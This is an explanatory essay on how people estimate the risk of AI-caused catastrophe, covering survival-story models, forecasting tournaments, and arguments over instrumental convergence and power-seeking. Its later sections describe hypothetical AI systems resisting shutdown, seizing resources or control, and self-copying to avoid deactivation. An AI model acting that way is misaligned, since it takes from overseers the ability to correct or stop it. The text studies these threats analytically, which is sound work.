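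Here, *alignment* means that powerful AI systems have no goals that lead them to destroy humanity. They could be indifferent to us. Cappelen and his co-authors expect conflict over resources and who controls the systems. They also argue that indifference wouldn't last, because if AI systems flew off into space and left us alone, companies would go back to work on systems they could exploit.

*Oversight* means that people can reliably detect and disable any system that tries to destroy humanity. Even small risks accumulate over thousands of years. A 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each decade, for example, adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years.

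Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the paper multiplies their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. It gives estimates from several imaginary people, shown here as chances of success.

| Way of surviving, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
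| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan puts the four chances of failure at 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to a risk of 21.6%. The pessimist gives each way of surviving nine times the chance of failure that the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's overall risk is 6,561 times as high.

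Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance has to give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance, if the plateaus fail, to keep the risk down to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues consider that a demanding level of confidence. Someone who gives the plateaus a 90% chance has to give alignment and oversight only a combined 50% chance to reach the same level of risk.

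Despite its title, the paper's calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's. Four things must all fail for a disaster to happen, so middling odds for each still produce a low risk. The authors argue that their approach shifts the burden of proof onto people who dismiss the danger, who must now explain how humanity will survive. In a commentary on the paper, Kate Vredenburgh describes this as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for exceptions. That assumption matters if the list of possibilities is incomplete, because any way of surviving that the authors overlook is counted as destruction, whereas any route to disaster that Carlsmith overlooks is counted as safety.

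### Upper and lower bounds

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung therefore proposes using both kinds of list. Survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and disaster stories give a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

The moderate optimist's 6.25% passes this test against Carlsmith's original 5%, but not against the estimate of more than 10% in the newer version of his argument. The optimist's figure should be higher than Carlsmith's, since it covers thousands of years and his stops at 2070. Someone drawn to both 6.25% and the newer estimate would have to revise one, unless the conflict comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The test is useful, but the bounds hold only if the credences behind them are sound. For example, exaggerating the chance of a technical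 plateau would make the supposed upper bound too low.

Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025), the three philosophers agreed to add this as a fifth story and accepted that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. If you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you will probably have covered the real one. But that confidence comes from experience of many parties, and nobody has seen how a civilisation survives superhuman AI. If unlisted stories had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the original four failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

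In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects to the estimates themselves. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. Instrumental convergence also doesn't determine how much power a system would seek. A father may want enough money and influence to look after his children without wanting to take over the world. Svarc argues that the case against alignment needs a much stronger premise: for a wide range of goals, a system's best option would be to seek power even if doing so destroyed humanity.

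Cappelen and colleagues replied that they had meant only to lower the estimated probability of alignment, not to show that it was negligible. They added that countries deter one another partly because their strength is comparable, which would not be true of people and vastly more powerful AI systems. This difference in power is a reason to worry about an AI that wants to destroy humanity, but it doesn't show how many systems would want to.

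### When one layer affects another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but questions the 50% credences that a person with no further information might put into it, because the ways of surviving overlap. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and that oversight would fail if alignment failed, because the overseeing AI must itself be aligned.

Grossi supposes that oversight starts with a 50% chance of success, split equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment fails, only the methods that don't need it can still work, and they have a 25% chance. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%, one and a half times the original 6.25%. A ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight. If Grossi divides the 50% equally among methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither, oversight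 has only a one-in-six chance once alignment and a ban have both failed, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

These figures rely on giving equal credence to possibilities we can't tell apart, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. The same principle can also lower the estimate. If we add a category for unknown survival stories and give it a 50% chance, the estimated risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If we then learn that the category contains four stories, and give each of those a 50% chance, the estimate falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on the unknown stories, and so nobody can put one on the overall risk. A more modest conclusion would be that 50% is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular story.

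Grossi also objects that models of this kind are linear, meaning that they treat each safeguard as a barrier that either stops an accident or lets it through to the next barrier. But trying one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose a frightening accident leads to a ban, and research loses its funding. Somebody eventually builds powerful AI anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself, and people have only outdated methods for overseeing it. The AI might also regard humanity as a threat because people had tried to prevent its creation.

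The chain rule can account for the effect of a failed attempt at a ban on oversight, but only if the person using it notices the problem. "The ban fails" covers futures in which nobody tried to introduce a ban and futures in which people tried and failed. If these are equally likely, and oversight has a 50% chance of working when nobody tried and a 30% chance when people tried and failed, the right number to use is 40%. The total will then be correct, but the 40% doesn't show that attempting a ban made oversight harder.

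In another commentary, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to bring about a ban on AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that widespread automation would also make AI harder to give up. Automation might therefore make people more willing to ban AI but less able to.

### Too many routes to disaster

A long list of routes to disaster can inflate an estimate of the risk, just as a long list of necessary steps can shrink it. If a reader gives each of six independent routes a 30% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 88%. Suppose the reader then notices that each route has three necessary steps and gives each step 50%. Each route now has a 12.5% chance. Dividing the question this way lowers the total to 55%, though the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

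Counting the routes can also mislead if they depend on the same fact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AGI could have many advantages over people in science and engineering, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that several of these would each be enough for it to outperform us quickly. If five advantages each had an independent 50% chance of being enough, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was. But perhaps none of them would help much if slow laboratory experiments hold science back. If all five depend only on whether that is the case, the chance that at least one is enough stays at 50%.

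Each route may also contain a hidden premise. In Soares's illustration, having less than 20 years to prepare is supposed to doom humanity. To defend this as a separate route, someone has to show that the shortage of time would be fatal even if alignment were fairly easy and researchers were competent. Likewise, for a poor research culture to count as a separate route, it has to be fatal even with plenty of time and an easy problem.

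We can see the effect if we keep the illustration's 50%, 75% and 60%, treat the three conditions as independent, and make up chances of disaster depending on how many conditions are missing.

| Conditions missing | Share of futures | Chance of disaster | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 0% | 0 |
| One | 45% | 40% | 18 |
| Two | 27.5% | 80% | 22 |
| All three | 5% | 100% | 5 |

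The risk is 45%, compared with 77.5% if any missing condition is fatal. Someone who thinks a single missing condition is nearly always fatal will get a risk close to 77.5%, but they have to defend that belief separately.

### Uncertain inputs can point either way

Uncertainty about the credences also affects the two kinds of argument differently. In the earlier example, two independent premises each deserved a credence of either 10% or 90%, and their product had a mean of 25% but a median of 9%. If disaster requires both premises, uncertainty lowers the median risk from 25% to 9%. If survival requires both, uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival by the same amount, which raises the median risk from 75% to 91%. Uncertainty leaves the mean risk unchanged, at 25% in the first case and 75% in the second.

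This difference comes from deciding which outcome needs several things to happen, not from how the premises are worded. If a disaster needs both premises, the typical chance of safety is 91%, whether we say that disaster requires both to be true or that safety requires at least one to be false. Bates assumed that disaster needs six things to happen and found that most of the simulated worlds were fairly safe. The same method, applied to a list of six things that survival needs, would tend to produce mostly dangerous worlds.

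## On which premises do forecasters disagree?

Carlsmith lists his premises separately, so other people can respond to each one and we can see where they disagree with him. In a project that began in 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions, about his six premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows the median of those answers.

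| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Product of the superforecasters' medians so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
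| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were more confident than he was that dangerous systems would be feasible, in demand and hard to make safe. Their main disagreement with him was about what would happen next, especially the fifth premise, permanent disempowerment, where his credence is eight times their 5%. They expected people to avoid permanent disempowerment 19 times out of 20, even after power-seeking AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. Soares also differed from Carlsmith most on this premise, but he gave it a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

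Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which a good forecasting record is little help. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% raises the product of the panel's estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Wording also accounts for some of the disagreement. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for the published spreadsheet.

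### Three totals from one panel

The superforecasters' median credence that all six premises are true was 1%, while multiplying their median credences for the individual premises gives 0.2%. The median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians, as a hypothetical panel of three shows.

| Forecaster | Premise A | Premise B, given A | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10% | 9% |
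| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cara | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1%, although two of the three forecasters think the chance is 9%. If the forecasters had ranked in the same order from lowest to highest credence on every premise, the two methods would have given the same result. Some superforecasters may also have given an overall answer that differed from the product of their own six credences.

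Good Judgment's survey asked about that possibility because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters had to say whether the product of their probabilities was much higher or lower than the probability they would have given directly for a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises were true. This comparison is fairer than the one in Bates's survey because both numbers cover the same routes to catastrophe.

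The same panel gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if somebody builds AGI by 2070. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so the chance of both is about 2.4%, though we are again multiplying medians. The later deadline probably explains much of the remaining difference from 1%. An AGI built in 2068 would have two years to cause a catastrophe that counts under Carlsmith's question, and 132 years under the question about AGI. The question about AGI also counts catastrophes that don't depend on one of his premises.

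The panel gave an 80% probability to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI. The answers are consistent because an APS system has to meet a lower standard, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after the review. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers without persuasive ones, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

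Carlsmith accepted that he couldn't ignore the panel's lower number altogether. If a higher number would have made him more worried, a lower one had to make him less worried. How much less depends on how surprising the lower number was. Suppose an author puts a risk at 10%, is 80% confident that a panel's number will be lower, and would move to 18% if it wasn't. The author must then move to 8% if the panel's number is lower, since 20% of 18% plus 80% of 8% is 10%. An author who had thought the two results equally likely would have to move to 2%. Carlsmith had not written down a prediction, but thought he would have expected the lower number.

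His first reason is weaker than it looks because, as he noted, much of the skill in forecasting may lie in weighing the considerations, which is hard to put into a written argument. A superforecaster could list only familiar points and still weigh them better than he did.

### A tournament that left the gap open

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for the causes of this disagreement in several projects. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

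After the tournament, participants also answered survey questions that assumed AGI by 2070. The comparison covers only those who completed the survey, so its starting figures differ slightly.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no supposition | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

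Assuming that AGI is built closes only part of the gap between forecasters' estimates of the risk by 2100, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens afterward. Extending the forecasts by another century narrows the gap much more. The comparison is rough because the questions that assumed AGI asked about extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it.

The teams' written reasons also show disagreement about later premises. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, partly because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others listed possible means, such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. The point about remote survivors is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but it matters less to Carlsmith's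 fifth premise, because those people could survive and still have no say in the future.

Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The people who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. But that top fifth contained only five people, and predicting colleagues' answers is a different skill from predicting events. The superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

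The arguing may also have been thinner than the tournament's name suggests. One participant recalled that there was barely any in their own group.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

The institute's next project tested whether more argument would reduce the disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

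| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

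By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also didn't disagree about whether very capable AI will exist by 2100. But the sceptics expected more than three centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that determines what happens in the world. Some of them thought physical abilities would matter as much as cognitive ones, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. So if a later premise requires a more powerful system than the capability premise describes, two forecasters can agree on the capability premise and still disagree about what AI will be able to do.

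The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. "Severe harm" in the last row covers extinction, a major fall in population and very low reported well-being. The two groups nearly agree on this broader question, which covers a longer period.

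Some of the differences go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

In the online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that this willingness came from the position they had to defend, since people who expect a break with the past have to explain why and can't just point to the record. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that when an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. A third noticed that the concerned group's summary of its position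 began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. On that view, the sceptics are the ones relying on a long chain of conditions. The sceptics had left this claim out when they summarised the concerned position.

The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, and it found the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The concerned group's 20% is therefore not a typical expert view, and the median AI expert in the tournament gave a much lower figure.

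*Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast interviews, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It used language models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found that the two sides rarely differ over present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

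### Which evidence would change people's minds?

If two people disagree about a premise, it helps to know which observations would bring them closer. Forecasters measure how useful an observation would be by its value of information, which depends on how far each possible result would move someone's credence and how likely each result is.

Suppose you put the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, and an alarming event with a 1% chance of happening would raise your credence to 60%. If the event doesn't happen, your credence falls to about 9.5%. A published test result is equally likely to be bad, which would raise your credence to 15%, or good, which would lower it to 5%. A simple way to compare the two is by the average size of the change in your credence, which is about 1 percentage point for the event and 5 for the test, even though the event could change your credence much more.

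Learning the answer itself would change your estimate by an average of 18 points, because there is a 10% chance that it would rise to 100% and a 90% chance that it would fall to zero. The average change from the test is 28% of that maximum, and from the event about 6%.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the idea to search for good questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

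The highest-scoring question, at about 6.3% of the maximum, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. Another, which scored 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take away many people's rights or property by 2030, for instance by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. A question about power-seeking AI systems that developers have to spend over $5 million trying to disable scored 1.6%. The researchers also scored ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, and the best of these reached 0.28%. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

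Superforecasters found questions about actual harm, the subject of Carlsmith's fourth premise, most informative. The experts also valued questions about whether anyone had aligned advanced AI, which bear on his third. A discovery about alignment might therefore change the experts' forecasts but barely affect the superforecasters'. McCaslin and colleagues considered the evidence for this difference weak. They had few participants, who answered very quickly. All the experts were worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference might come from the groups' training or from the views they already held.

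The two camps in the 2023 debate had run into the same difficulty. The answer to one of their best questions that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. One strong question for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would take such a demonstration seriously even though the theory behind it had not persuaded them, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Near-term economic effects, though often discussed, did little to separate the two camps.

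### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. AI had progressed faster than either group expected.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
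| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates. But advances in the same kind of language model produced all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

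The forecasters expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

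Newer forecasts have also predicted slower progress than has occurred. The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its first report (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of them.

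In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

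Both groups had by then raised their expectations of AI's impact. The panel used Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact, on which credit cards are level 7 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI's level in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

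Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

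### What a wrong capability forecast says about later premises

Superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger, as their answers to Carlsmith's premises show. They already gave his first premise 80%, so making it certain would raise their total only from 1% to 1.25%. Making all three of the early premises certain, with the others unchanged, would raise it to about 2.4%, still half of Carlsmith's 5%.

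But the later credences might change. Faster progress could leave governments and researchers less time to prepare, or produce systems well beyond the minimum that the early premises require. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, with AI still an assistant to human workers, and 10% if progress is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

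An expert might put the risk at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% otherwise. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall estimate is 3.6%. If surprising results raise that chance to 60%, the estimate rises to 6.8%. Further evidence about the speed of progress up to 2030 could not take it above 10%. To go higher, the expert would have to change their mind about what follows rapid progress.

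A mistake about capabilities could also undermine a forecaster's credence in a later premise if both came from the same assumption. Some sceptics in the 2023 debate believed that the world usually changes slowly, and so doubted that humanity could go extinct quickly. If the same belief led superforecasters to underestimate AI's test scores, their mistake is a reason to trust that belief less when they judge disempowerment. It isn't a strong reason, because the belief served forecasters well on many other questions, including those about jobs and economic output. A sceptic may also have grounds for doubt that the test scores don't affect, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places.

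The tournament allows a more direct check, since the same people made short-range forecasts and estimated long-range risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants' short-range forecasts had been so far and how much risk they expected by 2100. Their accuracy therefore gives us little basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

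Forecasting capabilities well doesn't guarantee good judgment about the later premises either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises depend heavily on politics, because they concern whether people will deploy unsafe systems and how people will respond to the damage.

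The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, but these too are mostly about whether things will happen, not what would follow if they did. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to the other. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions but have not yet shown they can do the same on conditional ones.

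## Will advanced AI systems pursue goals and seek power?

Carlsmith's third premise, which the superforecasters considered more likely than he did, concerns AI systems that would seek power in ways nobody intended. Fears of such systems rest on at least five claims, and evidence for one may not support the next. The table applies the claims to an imaginary AI system that runs a city's buses.

| Claim | What it would mean for the bus system |
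|---|---|
| The system plans towards objectives | It chooses routes and timetables because they serve a goal |
| The objectives are partly wrong | The goal is punctual buses, even if they skip stops to stay on time |
| Power would help | With more money and authority, it could make more buses punctual |
| The system would seek power | It tries to take over the traffic lights without permission |
| It would seek enough to disempower humanity | It tries to remove everyone's ability to interfere with the buses |

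Each claim is conditional on the ones above it. If a reader is already 95% sure that power would help, even a proof of that claim would hardly raise the probability that all five are true.

### Why almost any goal might call for power

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to survive, improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make a system kind. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could do so faster with more computers, and people might try to stop it from taking them.

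An AI system that aims to keep buses punctual would fail if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist both. Philosophers dispute whether it has a reason to resist a change of goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that a system can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its ends without preserving those ends.

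### Does capability bring consistent goals?

Another argument is meant to show that capable systems will have stable goals in the first place. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. A trader can charge it a cent to swap its apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The system then has an apple again but is three cents poorer. After 1,000 rounds it has lost $30. Yudkowsky and others argue that training will remove behaviour this wasteful, and that the remaining behaviour will look like maximising expected utility.

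Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that we can predict very little about a system's behaviour from this conclusion. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if we give a high score to every history in which it twitches and a low score to all others. We can describe any behaviour this way, so a system can avoid bad trades without having goals for the outside world. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025) that the argument also fails at an earlier step, because a system doesn't have to maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. The fruit trader's victim, for example, could keep its odd preferences and refuse any swap that would return it to a fruit it had already traded away.

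Experiments can test more directly how far AI systems plan. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that the larger models' choices fitted a single scale of values better. The choices were hypothetical, though, and a system may not act on its answers. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from simple subtasks, and found that most models did not make full use of them when pursuing a larger goal. Both results support the claim that systems plan towards objectives, but only to a degree, and neither concerns whether the objectives are dangerous.

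### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Shah and three colleagues, put instrumental convergence into mathematics. Its main idea is to count the reward functions that favour each option. (A reward function gives every situation a score, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest total.)

Suppose a system can either shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can choose outcome A or outcome B. We give shutdown, A and B scores of 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order.

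| Shut down | Outcome A | Outcome B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, even though nobody gave the system a desire to survive. If the system could reach ten outcomes by staying on, then staying on would be best in ten of every eleven cases, or about 91%.

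The theorem generalises this. Suppose the futures available under one option include a relabelled copy of those available under another. Then, whatever scores we give the futures, at least as many ways of rearranging those scores favour the first option as favour the second. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal systems would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such systems would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

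The theorem is about systems that act optimally for a given reward function. Developers don't choose a reward function at random, and training doesn't reliably produce a system that maximises the one they choose. Turner has since criticised applying the result to trained systems. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever processes inside a system led to it, and that the system need not end up pursuing reward.

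### Is power worth pursuing, or just useful to have?

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom goes from the claim that certain things would help many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). His example is that being a billionaire would help him achieve many goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

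Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which acts it would be more likely to choose than chance alone would suggest. He found that it would be biased towards three kinds of choices: those that leave less to luck, those that preserve its desires, and those that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. For example, if the agent only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building an arsenal would delay it. Gallow also told readers of a draft that the first and third biases can conflict, because a path with more choices later tends to be less predictable.

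These results depend on how the agent's desires are generated. Gallow's random agent might love one possible world and hate another that differs from it by a grain of sand. Real agents probably value similar outcomes similarly, and it isn't obvious how the biases would change if the model's agent did too.

The most careful reply is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. Suppose an agent must choose between a café that serves coffee and tea and one that serves coffee, tea and juice, and we know nothing about its tastes. There is a one-in-three chance that it likes juice best, in which case it picks the second café. Otherwise both cafés serve its favourite, so we can treat its choice as a coin toss. Overall, it has a two-in-three chance of picking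 the café with more options.

If both cafés serve all three drinks but the first gets one order in ten wrong, any agent with a preference will choose the second. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power are somewhat similar, since they help with nearly any goal. An agent would also give something up or take some risk to get them.

Most real choices involve trade-offs. If one café has a longer menu but another has better service, we can't say which gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants to drink. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is true but may not predict much. It becomes more predictive if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, just as a café that could serve anything without mistakes would suit almost everyone. He doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk, because he is unsure whether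 a default tendency to seek power would be hard to remove.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than it appears from their conclusions. Both find that a random agent tends to keep its options open, but Gallow doesn't count this as seeking power in the ordinary sense. Neither establishes what an agent would give up to keep those options.

### How badly wrong would the goals have to be?

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people.

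The usual reply is that AI systems will be misaligned, so they won't have human scruples. Thorstad answers that nearly any system will be misaligned to some degree, for example by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it could outweigh everything.

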